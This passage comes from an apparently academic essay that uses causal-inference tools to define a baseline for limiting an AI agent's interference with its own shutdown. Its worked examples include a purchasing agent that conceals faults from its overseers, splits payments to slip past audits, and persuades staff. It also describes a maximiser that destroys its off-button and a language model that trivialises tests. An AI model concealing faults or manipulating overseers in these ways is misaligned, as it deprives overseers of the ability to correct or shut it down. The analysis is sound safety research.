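Rubin illustrates the problem with an invented population of four types of patient, sorted by whether they would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it.

| Type of patient | Share | Average score if treated | Average score if untreated | Effect of the drug on the score |
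|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | +200 |
| Survives only if treated | 40% | 600 | undefined | undefined |
| Survives only if untreated | 20% | undefined | 800 | undefined |
| Dies either way | 20% | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The drug raises scores by 200 points for the only patients who would have a score with or without it. But a doctor who compared only the survivors would find an average of 700 among treated patients and 750 among untreated ones, and would wrongly conclude that the drug makes life worse for those who survive, because the two groups of survivors are different mixtures of people. Rubin's solution, called principal stratification, is to estimate the effect only for the patients who would survive either way.

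In the case of shutdown, the "treatment" is switching the agent on, and "survival" means that there is a running agent for the overseers to decide about. Since there is a running agent only if someone switched it on, every occasion belongs in the second row of Rubin's table. The first row, the only one where he can define an effect, is empty, whereas in a medical trial it can contain patients who would survive with or without the treatment.

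If the firm would have started a substitute agent, there would be a shutdown decision in both worlds, so the first row would have a value in each. But the two decisions would be about different agents, which causes the problem with replacements described in the previous section.

Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, state the dependence in terms of sufficient causes, which are sets of conditions that together guarantee an outcome. They list nine types of sufficient cause for a good quality-of-life score. Some involve the drug and some involve the patient's age, but all nine include the patient's survival. Similarly, any set of conditions that guarantees a decision to shut the agent down must include a running agent. A bad score also requires a living patient, and Gonçalves and colleagues leave the score undefined for the dead instead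 of counting it as bad. Letting an agent run (H = 0) likewise requires a running agent, so the decision has no value without one.

### What a fill-in value measures

The obvious repair is to stipulate a value for H in the absent world, which can be called a fill-in value. H = 0 seems natural because nobody shuts down an agent that isn't there, and H = 1 seems natural because an agent that was never switched on is already off. The running example shows the effect of both values and of two less obvious ones: 0.05, which the overseers' rule gives if someone applies it blindly, and 0.22, the rate for the honest agent.

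| Stipulated P_base(H = 1) | Gap for the honest agent (rate 0.22) | Gap for the concealing agent (rate 0.135) | Agents that meet a tolerance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.135 | Those whose overseers almost never shut them down |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.085 | Those whose overseers rarely learn of a fault |
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.085 | Those with a shutdown rate of 0.20 to 0.24, for whatever reason |
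| 1 | 0.78 | 0.865 | Those whose overseers almost always shut them down |

With H = 0 filled in, concealment looks better than honesty, because the concealing agent is closer to never facing shutdown. An agent that talked its overseers out of ever considering shutdown would score zero. An honest agent that never commits a fault still has a shutdown rate of 0.05 because of the overseers' general unease, and this exceeds the tolerance. To satisfy the limit, it would have to reduce their unease. If the limit ranks above the agent's task, as in the lexical ordering of Benavoli and colleagues, the agent would do this before any purchasing. The one-sided version, which restricts only decreases in the chance of shutdown, would permit everything, because no probability is lower than zero.

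With H = 1, the honest agent does better than the concealing one, but both are far outside the limit. An agent can comply only by getting its overseers to shut it down at least 98% of the time. Even if it committed a fault every time and confessed to each, the rate would reach only 90%, so it would have to do something more alarming. Thornley's second requirement, that the agent should not try to cause the button to be pressed, rules this out.

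The argument for H = 1 also confuses whether the agent is running with what its overseers decided about shutting it down. In the absent world the agent is not running, but its overseers made no decision about shutdown either way. H records that decision, so it has no value there.

The argument for H = 0 makes a subtler substitution, replacing the overseers' decision with a count of shutdowns. Rubin mentions a study of job training and wages, and notes that wages are defined only for people with jobs. A person without a job has zero income from work, but no wage. Similarly, overseers shut down an absent agent zero times, but their decision about it has no value. With H = 0, the gap measures how many more shutdowns happen when a firm has an agent than when it doesn't, and a firm with no agents has none to shut down.

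*Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes the corresponding approach in medicine, which combines death and the quality-of-life score into a single composite outcome. This gives a well-defined causal effect, but it mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the score. The honest purchasing agent's whole gap of 0.22 comes from the presence of an agent rather than from anything improper. The concealing agent's gap of 0.135 mixes that same effect with the effect of concealment, which has the opposite sign.

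Rubin also objects to scoring dead patients as zero. If the four types of patient in his table were equally common, replacing the undefined scores with zeros would make the drug's average effect (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0. The drug would then appear useless, a conclusion that Rubin says "conflates facts with value judgments". The zero expresses a view about how bad death is compared with a poor quality of life, and patients differ about that. In *Rejoinder to Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (2006), a reply to commentators, Rubin makes the same objection to giving the dead the lowest possible score. A fill-in value for H would also look like a measurement but contain a judgment about how often overseers ought to shut down a blameless agent.

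If someone has to make a judgment, the 0.22 in the third row of the table is appealing because it gives the honest agent a gap of zero. One difficulty is that showing 0.22 is the right figure takes a separate argument, which has to consider what an honest agent would have reported and to which the absent world contributes nothing.

A fixed figure also stays the same when the agent's conduct changes, so the more careful honest agent in the running example, with a shutdown rate of 0.135, would break the limit. A concealing agent that commits faults 40% of the time has a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.22. It complies perfectly because its extra faults raise the chance of shutdown by as much as its lies reduce it.

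One could also give H a third value, "no decision", much as Rubin marks the dead patients' scores with an asterisk. This describes the absent world accurately. But a limit that depends only on the probability of H = 1 would give the same result as setting H = 0, since the probability of a shutdown decision is zero in that world. If the limit used all three values, the largest difference would be 1 for every agent, honest or not, because "no decision" has probability 1 in the absent world and 0 whenever the agent is running. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same problem with the AI's own electricity consumption.

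### Reading the decision off a wire

Armstrong and Levinstein propose a way to handle variables that might lose their meaning in one of the two worlds. Their long list of measurements includes the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, which doesn't exist in some possible worlds. They suggest defining the variable as the output of a particular wire, whatever that output means. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry a blank signal or noise, but its output could still be compared between the two worlds.

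The same could be done for shutdown. Let W = 1 if the line from the overseers' console to the computer room carries a stop signal, and W = 0 otherwise. The line exists whether or not anyone has started the agent, so W has a value in both worlds, and an engineer could estimate P_base(W = 1).

But the value of W in the absent world depends on how the line is wired. If the console sends a signal to stop the agent, the line is silent in the absent world and W = 0. For safety, many machines instead run only while they receive a "keep going" signal, so that a broken wire stops them. If the agent works this way, nobody sends the signal when there is no agent, and the line shows a stop. The first design gives the first row of the table above, and the second gives the last row. An electrician's wiring decision, made without baselines in mind, has replaced the modeller's stipulation.

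Armstrong and Levinstein don't need to care what each wire means, because no single item on so long a list matters much. A limit on interference with shutdown rests on one variable, so the meaning of that variable matters a great deal. Comparing the wire's physical condition in the two worlds would still show if the agent had cut it or fed a false signal into it. Interference with carrying out a decision leaves traces in equipment, which also exists in the world without the agent, but interference with making the decision may leave no trace in that equipment.

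### Never built, never switched on, never noticed

"The world without the agent" could mean several things, and the objection affects them differently. It could mean a world where nobody ever built the agent. Both presuppositions fail there because there is no agent and no activity for the overseers to stop, so they make no decision about shutdown.

In another, the developers built the system but nobody ever switched it on. Armstrong and Levinstein's blocked start signal creates a world like this. The phrase "this agent" now refers to a stored program, which the overseers can decide to start, keep in storage or delete. This answers half of version (a), but the objection still holds because the overseers cannot stop something that isn't running.

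The decision not to start the system is a poor substitute for the decision to shut it down, even though both leave the agent off. A firm deciding whether to start a system has no purchasing record to go on. Its answer doesn't reflect how it would respond to a fault, and concealment matters only because of that response. If a firm offered such a system would decline to start it one time in twenty, using that decision would set the baseline at 0.05, which gives the gaps in the second row of the table and again favors the concealing agent.

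Imagining the system stored but not running can support a limit on interference with decisions about starting, copying or deleting it, though not with its shutdown. Those decisions may matter as much as shutdown does. But most of what a firm knows about a system before starting it comes from trial runs, in which the system was on and could have hidden its faults. To ask what the firm would have decided without the system's influence, one would have to remove the system from its own trial, and the same objection would then apply to the trial.

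In a third world, the agent runs but its overseers don't know that it exists. It makes sense to ask whether they shut it down, because there is a running agent. They don't, because people don't decide to stop something they have never heard of, so P_base(H = 1) = 0. It may be odd to say that they "let" it run without knowing of it, but it does run and they do nothing to stop it. This zero is much easier to defend as a fact than the stipulated one.

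This baseline gives the same results. The honest agent's gap is 0.22, the concealing agent's is 0.135, and an agent that hid itself completely would match the baseline exactly. A limit on interference should prevent the overseers' ignorance, but this baseline treats it as normal. A baseline can therefore avoid the objection by giving H a value and still be useless, because that value may be the wrong one to compare with.

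### Comparing the overseers' criteria

The most promising reply is to look at the standards behind the decision instead of the decision itself. A firm can have a policy on software that makes purchases before it has any such software, for example "stop any system that makes an unauthorized payment". One can then compare the policy in a world with this agent and a world without it, and ask whether the agent changed it.

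Version (a) of the objection doesn't apply to such a policy because a conditional can introduce the thing it is about. "If a system makes an unauthorized payment, we stop it" introduces a system, just as "If there is a knave" introduces a knave. But the policy has to describe how the overseers are disposed to respond. On one logical treatment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a conditional with a false first half is automatically true. In a firm with no systems, "if a system misbehaves, we stop it" and "if a system misbehaves, we keep it" would then both be true, and comparing the policies would tell us nothing.

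In the running example, the overseers' criteria are two probabilities: 0.9 for shutting down an agent with a known fault and 0.05 for shutting down one without. If an honest agent persuades them that unauthorized payments are a normal cost of automation, and the first probability drops to 0.4, its shutdown rate falls from 0.22 to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. There are two ways to measure this change, and neither requires anyone to make a shutdown decision about an absent agent. One is to compare the criteria directly, which shows a drop of 0.5 in the overseers' response to a known fault. The other is to apply the old criteria to the evidence the overseers actually had, which gives 0.22, and compare that with the actual rate of 0.12. The gap of 0.10 is well outside the tolerance.

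A company with many offices could test this experimentally by choosing at random which offices get the agent, then later giving overseers in every office the same written cases. In one case, a purchasing system might have paid a supplier nobody approved and recovered the money within a week, and the overseers would say whether they would stop it. The answers from offices without the agent would show what the criteria would have been without its influence, and each written case would give the overseers a system to judge. Random assignment plays the same role as the noisy gas in Armstrong and Levinstein's design. Outside changes, such as a new law that makes every office stricter, would not be attributed to the agent because they would appear in both groups.

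The method has limits. People who have never dealt with such a system may not have firm criteria, and what they say about a written case may differ from what they would do under pressure with invoices waiting. A change in the criteria can also be proper. Suppose the honest agent confesses its faults, the firm recovers the money easily every time, and the overseers decide for themselves that 0.9 was too strict. The figure might drop to 0.4 in this case too, and the comparison would flag the change just as it flagged the persuasion. The programmers in Soares and colleagues' example, who press the button less often because their agent has impressed them, are in the same position. Someone would still have to look at how the overseers changed their minds.

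A more serious limit is that the concealing agent passes. Its overseers would shut down an agent with a known fault 90% of the time, just as they would if they had never heard of the concealing agent. Applying these criteria to the evidence they had gives a shutdown probability of 0.135, which is also their actual rate, so the gap is zero. The agent controlled what they knew without changing their criteria. The criteria can exist without the agent, but the evidence overseers apply them to is about the agent's conduct, so it exists only if the agent has been running.

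## Removing only what the agent tells its overseers

In the purchasing example, the concealing agent does damage only through its reports, so a more targeted baseline would leave the agent running and remove only the reports. Under this partial absence, the agent still makes its purchases and the audit still produces its findings, but a default replaces whatever the agent would have told its overseers before they decide whether to shut it down.

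The agent is still running in this baseline, so the presupposition objection doesn't apply. On every occasion the overseers either shut it down or let it run, so P_base(H = 1) is well defined. If the treatment in Rubin's table is the agent's reports rather than its existence, every occasion belongs in the row of patients who survive with or without treatment.

When a decision is about something other than the AI, an analyst can remove the AI completely. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) compares a clinician's diagnosis using AI image reading with the diagnosis the same clinician would have made unaided. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how far an AI model changes people's beliefs and choices about public policy, finance and health, and its comparison group reads flip cards instead of talking to the model. The patient in the first paper and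 the money people have to invest in the second exist with or without the AI. A shutdown decision is about the AI itself, so an analyst can replace only the AI's messages and has to keep the AI in the comparison.

### Cutting one route

On the diagram of the shutdown decision, the agent (A) can influence H by three routes:

- what it chooses to say: A → R → H
- what it did, as its reports describe it: A → C → R → H
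- what it did, as the overseers find out for themselves: A → C → I → H

An ordinary intervention such as do(R = "all is well") sets the whole variable R, so it blocks both routes that pass through the reports. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) develops a finer tool. In one example, a drug gives some patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting everyone's headaches to zero gives the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons. The manufacturer needs to remove only the arrow from the drug to headaches. Pearl also describes a firm that is considering hiding a decision from a competitor. Hiding it would remove only the effects that come through the competitor's reaction.

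Pearl defines the effect of a cause along chosen routes by comparing the cause's actual value, x, with a reference value, x\*. In a modified model, the influence of x passes along the chosen routes, while every other arrow carries the value it would have under x\*. The path-specific effect is the difference between the outcome in this model and the outcome under x\*.

Pearl was not writing about shutdown, but the same construction gives a baseline for it. Let a be the actual agent and a\* a reference agent that reports every fault. Leaving out the chance terms, the baseline is

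P_base(H = 1) = P( f_H( I_a , f_R(a\*, C_a) ) = 1 )

Here f_H is the rule for the overseers' decision and f_R is the rule for reports. C_a is what the actual agent does, and I_a is what the overseers find out about it on their own. The reference agent replaces the actual agent only in reporting, and it reports on the actual agent's conduct.

| Agent | Fault rate | P(H = 1) | P_base(H = 1) | Gap |
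|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Honest and careful | 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Concealing | 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.22 | 0.085 |
| Concealing and careless | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Using a fixed baseline of 0.22 wrongly counted the careful, honest agent as interfering with shutdown and cleared the careless, concealing one. Removing only what the agent tells its overseers gives the right result for both, because the baseline then changes with the agent's conduct.

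Setting every report to "all is well" would reverse the verdicts. The baseline would then be 0.135 for any agent with a fault rate of 0.2, so the concealing agent would have no gap and the honest agent would have a gap of 0.085. Fixing the reports this way would also block the proper way for overseers to learn of an honest agent's faults. If the reports were left blank instead, we would need to know how overseers interpret a missing report.

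The formula differs from Pearl's only in that he holds the unchosen routes at their reference values, while the baseline above holds them at their actual values. If the reference were "no agent", his version would require the overseers' decision in a world without the agent, and that decision is undefined. The baseline above never uses that world. With a running reference agent a\*, the two agree in that the gap equals the whole effect of replacing a\* with a, minus Pearl's path-specific effect along the two routes that pass through conduct.

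### Training an agent to disregard a route

The same cut can serve as a training objective. An early version appears in Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a forum post that credits the idea to Chris Olah, and its example happens to be a shutdown button. The agent looks for the best action while treating the state of the button as already drawn from its own usual behavior, so that this particular action cannot change it. It has four options, and its payoff depends on whether the button counts as pressed:

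| Action | Payoff if unpressed | Payoff if pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, after which people press the button | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and gets 9. Taylor's agent treats the probability of a press as a fixed p, so shutting down is worth 10p, pressing the button 5p, making 10 paperclips 10(1 − p), and destroying the button 9(1 − p). Destroying the button is always slightly worse than making 10 paperclips, and pressing it is worse than shutting down. The only consistent solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half, which makes p equal to 0.5.

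So the agent leaves the button alone, but its real payoff is always 0, because nobody presses the button when the agent shuts down and somebody does when it makes paperclips. A comment on the post identifies another problem. Suppose a coin toss determines whether people will press the button, and the agent sees the coin. The agent ignores this warning because its calculation treats the button's state as independent of the coin, so it won't wind down its work early even when its overseers are obviously about to stop it.

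In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the idea to many steps. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. So is a performance measure that another system relies on, since designers may want the agent not to influence that system. They do not discuss shutdown decisions, but these fit the description well, because Soares and colleagues showed how hard it is to set a reward for being shut down, and overseers can be persuaded.

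The method splits the world at each step into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. The designers choose a default action and work out the values Z would take if the agent performed it. They then score each action the agent might take in a modified model, where S responds to the action as usual but Z keeps its default values. The score, U(π, Z_ā, a), is the return from taking action a and then following policy π, with Z as it would have been under the default action ā.

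An agent trained on this score has no *instrumental control incentive* over Z. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as having this incentive over a variable if choosing its influence on that variable, separately from everything else its action does, would affect its reward. The incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path from the agent's decision through the variable to its reward. The modified model has no such path because it has no arrows from the agent's action to Z.

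Suppose the audit has missed a fault, and the purchasing agent earns 10 if it keeps running and nothing if its overseers shut it down. Concealing the fault is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and confessing is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so ordinary training favors concealment. If training instead scores the agent as though the overseers had received an honest report, which leads to a 0.9 chance of shutdown, both choices are worth 1. This removes the agent's incentive to lie, but an incentive to tell the truth has to come from some other part of its training.

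Farquhar and colleagues call the distribution of Z under the default its "natural" distribution, and suggest three ways to estimate it:

- **Policy baseline.** Simulate how Z would evolve if a trusted policy were choosing the actions. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline.** Use a rule for how Z usually changes from one step to the next.
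- **Fixed state.** Keep Z at its present value, which is reasonable if it would not have changed much.

Whichever the designers choose, the default must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive returns.

A policy baseline for an overseer's confidence in the purchasing agent would be the level of confidence that truthful reporting would have produced. A state baseline might have that confidence rise slightly with each quiet month, and a fixed state would keep it at its level on the day the agent started work. The last two ignore the faults the agent actually commits, so an agent scored against them would plan as if its overseers never reacted to its mistakes.

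Their simplest experiment shows that the method can lower an agent's reward. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate part. A standard agent pushes the person aside and gets 10. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path expects no reward from the short path, so it takes the long one and gets 1. If the score also included a penalty of 11 for pushing, which the designers hadn't known to add, the standard agent's choice would score −1 and the other agent's would still score 1.

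The path-specific agent will still use an opening it didn't plan. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which was now clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, but it is less welcome in a shutdown setting. If a mail filter blocked the agent's confession, the agent would find its overseers wrongly reassured, and this objective would give it no reason to send the confession again.

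### What an experiment can find out

The baseline in the first table of this section is fairly easy to estimate. An analyst needs to know how often the actual agent commits faults, how often the audit finds them, what an honest agent would report about given conduct, and how overseers respond to each combination of report and audit finding. Ordinary records or trials supply this information if no hidden factor influences several of these at once.

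A small change to the default makes the problem much harder. Suppose the default is instead the report that the reference agent would have made about *its own* purchases. The overseers would then receive a report on one agent's conduct and audit findings on another's. The baseline would depend on how often the two agents would have committed faults on the same days, which nobody can observe because only one of them does the purchasing on any given day. Suppose both have a fault rate of 0.2. If their faults always coincide, the baseline is 0.22. If the faults are independent, overseers learn of a fault with probability 0.28 and the baseline is 0.288. If the faults never coincide, the baseline is 0.305. With a tolerance of 0.02, an honest agent with a shutdown rate of 0.22 complies in the first case and breaks the limit in the others.

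Statisticians call the variable that causes the trouble a "recanting witness". The cause affects it directly, and it passes that effect on by both a chosen route and an unchosen one. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, when there are no hidden variables, a path-specific effect can be identified from data if and only if it has no recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) sets out this criterion. In the changed version, the witness is the agent's conduct, which would have to be the actual agent's for the audit and the reference agent's for the report. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes such effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions. An analyst can sometimes at least set limits, as with the range from 0.22 to 0.305. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives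 limits for a related quantity, the part of an effect that bypasses two intermediate variables in sequence.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their objective has this problem as soon as an agent acts over more than one step. Suppose the overseers use the purchasing agent's June report to write July's purchasing rules, then consider the same report at the end of July when deciding whether to shut the agent down. To remove the report from that decision without changing the agent's conduct in July, the counterfactual must use the agent's own June report when the overseers write the rules and the default report when they decide about the shutdown.

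A simulation can do this because it can run July twice with the same chance events, which is why Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulation. A firm could sometimes do it too. If one team writes the rules and another decides on shutdown, the firm can send the real report to the first team and the default to the second. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, show that experimenters can sample some counterfactual distributions directly, although many researchers had thought this impossible for all of them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a medical example, in which an interface can send different reports of a patient's health to the physician and an AI assistant while the patient's health stays the same. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), Raghavan and Bareinboim work out what analysts can infer from such data and how to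 bound the rest. The remaining obstacle is human memory, because a person who both writes the rules and decides on shutdown can't have read the real report for one purpose and not for the other.

Another approach avoids mixed worlds. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that no experiment can give one person two levels of the same treatment at once, so a quantity that depends on both does not correspond to any experiment. They suggest asking whether the treatment has separate components that an experimenter could administer independently. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) lists this among the main alternatives now in use, along with methods that set the intermediate variable at random.

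For the purchasing agent, the components would be buying and reporting. A firm could measure the baseline in an ordinary trial by running the concealing agent's buying software with an honest agent's reporting software and recording how often overseers shut the combination down. Robins and colleagues describe a study of a drug for river blindness in which participants also had access to a clinic that treated side effects. To learn what the clinic did for people who chose the drug as they would have outside the trial, researchers would have to let them choose before telling them about the clinic. Similarly, the buying software must not have information about who will write the report. If it did, it might commit fewer faults because they would be disclosed, and its conduct in the trial would then differ from its actual conduct.

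Some agents have no separate reporting module to remove. If a single language model both buys and reports, a firm would have to intercept its messages instead. The model may soon notice the interception if it remembers what it meant to say and the overseers reply to something else.

### When the agent has no reason to interfere

Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the side effects it has no incentive to cause are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability*, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They think a reward program on a separate computer may be stable. They think political preferences may be too, since those preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. One bad outcome from ordinary behavior proves a system unstable, but they know of no general way to prove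 a system stable.

The second experiment deliberately used an unstable system. Neural networks recommended articles of 10 types to users of 10 types. Users who got articles they liked came back more often, and by assumption everyone grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. The designers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence their loyalty. Across 100 random seeds, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The three ways of choosing a default performed about equally well, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. But preferences still drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, and they drifted faster whenever it predicted well, because accurate predictions meant showing people more of the same.

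Overseers may be unstable in a similar way. People tend to trust a system more, and check it less, the longer it runs without visible trouble. An agent with no interest in the shutdown decision would still produce this effect by working competently. In a benign example from Soares and colleagues, programmers press the shutdown button less often because their agent has impressed them. The drift is more worrying if the firm keeps whichever version of the agent gets the best ratings for its reports. It would then keep reassuring versions even if none of them had ever aimed to avoid shutdown.

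In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Armstrong and Gorman argue that the incentive itself may return in another form. They were criticising a construction from *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), in which a recommender picks posts by predicting what users would click on if their opinions had not changed. Their counterexample is a mobile game that matches a beginner with an expert who wields an expensive mace. The beginner comes to overrate the mace and buys it. To prevent this, the designers have the AI predict purchases from the player's original opinion of the weapons. But watching the expert also teaches the beginner how to use a mace. Skill and opinion always change together, so the data contain no player with the new skill and the old opinion. An AI that has learned to predict purchases from skill alone will keep promoting the mace,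 and its predictions will fit every case it has seen.

Tom Everitt replied that the lack of a control incentive had never meant that a variable was safe from side effects. Armstrong and Gorman thought the danger was greater, because the agent could learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

The purchasing agent could present the same problem as the mace. Suppose versions of it that write reassuring reports also produce tidy invoices. A model trained to predict the overseers' decision "with default reports" would then have no training examples that pair tidy invoices with a default report. It may attribute the overseers' leniency to the invoices and set the baseline too low. The experiments described above would help, because a firm that replaces reports at random creates the missing cases. Armstrong and Gorman's objection is therefore strongest when the designers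 can only observe the agent and can't run such experiments.

More recent work targets the incentive by changing how training credits actions over time, instead of focusing on paths in a diagram. Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, credits an agent's early steps with whatever they make possible later, so an agent can learn to tamper first and benefit afterwards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that credits each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgment of its future usefulness, regardless of what happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. It learned to make the tests trivial to pass by giving them all the same correct output under ordinary training, but not under the new method.

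They use the criterion from *Agent Incentives* to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the approval it receives for the current step, for example by making a rater believe that the action will turn out well. A purchasing agent trained this way would gain nothing by falsely reassuring its overseers in June so that they would leave it unchecked in July. It could still gain if its June report looked better than it should to the overseers rating it that month.

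### What counts as telling the overseers

All of this assumes that someone has decided which of the agent's effects are reports. Taylor warned that the channel would be difficult to define precisely, and Farquhar and colleagues list drawing the causal graph among their unsolved problems. The diagram separates reports from conduct, but a working purchasing agent sends weekly summaries, keeps a log, issues orders, fills a warehouse, and talks to suppliers and clerks, who in turn talk to the overseers. Any of these can inform or mislead the people who decide on shutdown.

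The cautious response is to remove more than what the agent tells its overseers. The table below shows the results for an agent with a fault rate of 0.2 as the comparison removes channels one at a time. It assumes that a removed channel goes blank and that overseers infer nothing from this. As before, the audit finds half of all faults. The lower detection rates are invented to show the pattern.

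| What the comparison removes | Share of faults the overseers learn of | P_base(H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the overseers | 1/2 | 0.135 |
| Also the logs the agent writes | 1/5 | 0.084 |
| Also its orders and invoices | 1/20 | 0.059 |
| Also missing money and anything suppliers or clerks pass on | None | 0.05 |
| Also every sign that the agent exists | None | 0 |
| The agent itself | No faults to learn of | No value |

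Each removal closes off a possible means of deception but also takes away something the decision is about. By the fourth row, the overseers know nothing about the conduct of the agent they are deciding on. Their shutdown rate is 0.05, the same rate their rule gives when someone applies it blindly to a world with no agent. In the fifth row they have never heard of the agent, and in the last the presupposition objection applies again. The decision has a value until the final step, but it stops being a useful standard by the fourth row, because it no longer depends on anything the agent does.

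Another option is to fill the channels with a reference agent's output instead of leaving them blank. If the reference agent replaces only the messages, the baseline is 0.22, and the comparison exposes the concealing agent. If it also replaces the orders and invoices, it is now doing the buying, and the comparison is with a different agent. If that agent is honest and careful, with a fault rate of 0.1, the baseline is 0.135, which the concealing agent matches exactly, so the comparison doesn't expose it. The same problem arises with a replacement agent in the world where the agent failed to start.

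A related comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post notes that a modeller can always replace a route through an intermediate variable with a single arrow, or split an arrow by adding a variable, without changing the model's predictions. The number of boxes between the agent and its overseers in a diagram therefore depends on the level of detail the modeller chooses. Another comment imagines designers who keep splitting off new variables and giving each one its default value. The agent gradually loses its ability to act sensibly in the real world, until the designers might as well have used a random number generator.

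It is better to draw the boundary by cutting arrows than by removing whole channels, because most channels carry both what the agent did and how it chose to present it. The bank's automatic record of a payment is conduct and belongs with what the overseers find out for themselves, while the note the agent typed beside the payment is a report. A purchase order contains both, since the amount is conduct and the sentence justifying it is a report. Robins and colleagues suggest a practical test for treatments that can be applied to each channel, which is whether someone could replace the presentation and leave the conduct unchanged.

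Statements from third parties are harder to classify. A supplier who complains of a duplicate payment is reporting something the supplier saw, so the comparison should keep the complaint. A clerk who assures the overseers that the new system is excellent may be repeating what the agent told them. If the comparison removes the agent's messages to the overseers but not its messages to the clerk, the agent could easily get around the limit by persuading the clerk instead, and an agent under pressure to do so would. But the clerk has probably also watched the agent work, and may not know how much of their opinion came from each source. A firm could randomise what the agent's messages to staff contain, as it does with the reports. The comparison would then cover everyone the overseers listen to, which may be the whole staff in a small company.

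Some concealment doesn't depend on what the agent tells its overseers. Suppose the agent splits each unauthorized payment into ten smaller ones, all below the size that auditors check, and reports as usual that all is well. If this cuts the share of faults that the audit finds from a half to a quarter, the agent's shutdown rate is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0925. A comparison that blanks the agent's messages also gives 0.0925, because the small payments are still there, so the gap is zero. Cutting an arrow can't separate the payment from its disguise, because the way the agent paid is the disguise. A default report that disclosed every fault would raise the baseline to 0.22 and reveal a gap of 0.1275, but whoever supplied that report would have to know about faults that the auditors had missed.

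## What the overseers see in place of the missing reports

Cutting the arrow from the agent to its reports means the overseers don't get a message they were expecting, so the baseline has to specify what, if anything, they receive instead. An honest agent's report would be ideal, but few firms have anyone who could write it. A firm can instead send the overseers nothing, send them a message from another source, or hold back some of the agent's real reports and record what happens.

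These options give very different baselines for the same two purchasing agents. The direction of the difference matters here, so the gap is now P(H = 1) − P_base(H = 1), without the absolute value. A negative gap means shutdown is less likely with the agent's reports than in the baseline.

| What the overseers receive | P_base(H = 1) | Gap for the honest agent (rate 0.22) | Gap for the concealing agent (rate 0.135) |
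|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and they are suspicious | 0.63 | −0.41 | −0.495 |
| Nothing, and they don't hold it against the agent | 0.135 | +0.085 | 0 |
| Reports from a simple monitor that notices 80% of faults | 0.203 | +0.017 | −0.068 |
| Nothing, because the firm withholds reports at random, and they allow for hidden faults | 0.22 | 0 | −0.085 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, both agents break the limit if silence makes the overseers suspicious. If it doesn't, the concealing agent stays within the limit and the honest one breaks it. Only the last two rows give the verdicts we would want.

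### Silence as evidence

Suppose the reports stop and the overseers treat the silence as a bad sign. They still shut the agent down with probability 0.9 when the audit finds a fault, which happens one time in ten. When the audit finds nothing, they now shut it down with probability 0.6. The baseline probability of shutdown is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, and compared with that, both agents seem to have greatly suppressed shutdown.

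The overseers' 0.6 chance of shutting down the agent after silence and a clean audit is reasonable. Suppose an agent with a fault to hide always goes quiet, while an agent with nothing to hide goes quiet 7% of the time because of a glitch. If the probability of a fault that the audit misses is 0.1 and the probability of no fault is 0.8, then silence after a clean audit comes from a hidden fault with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.07), or about 0.64. If the overseers' chance of shutting the agent down rises linearly with the probability of a fault, from 0.05 when they are sure there is none to 0.9 when they are sure there is one, then their chance of shutting it down here is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.64, or just under 0.6.

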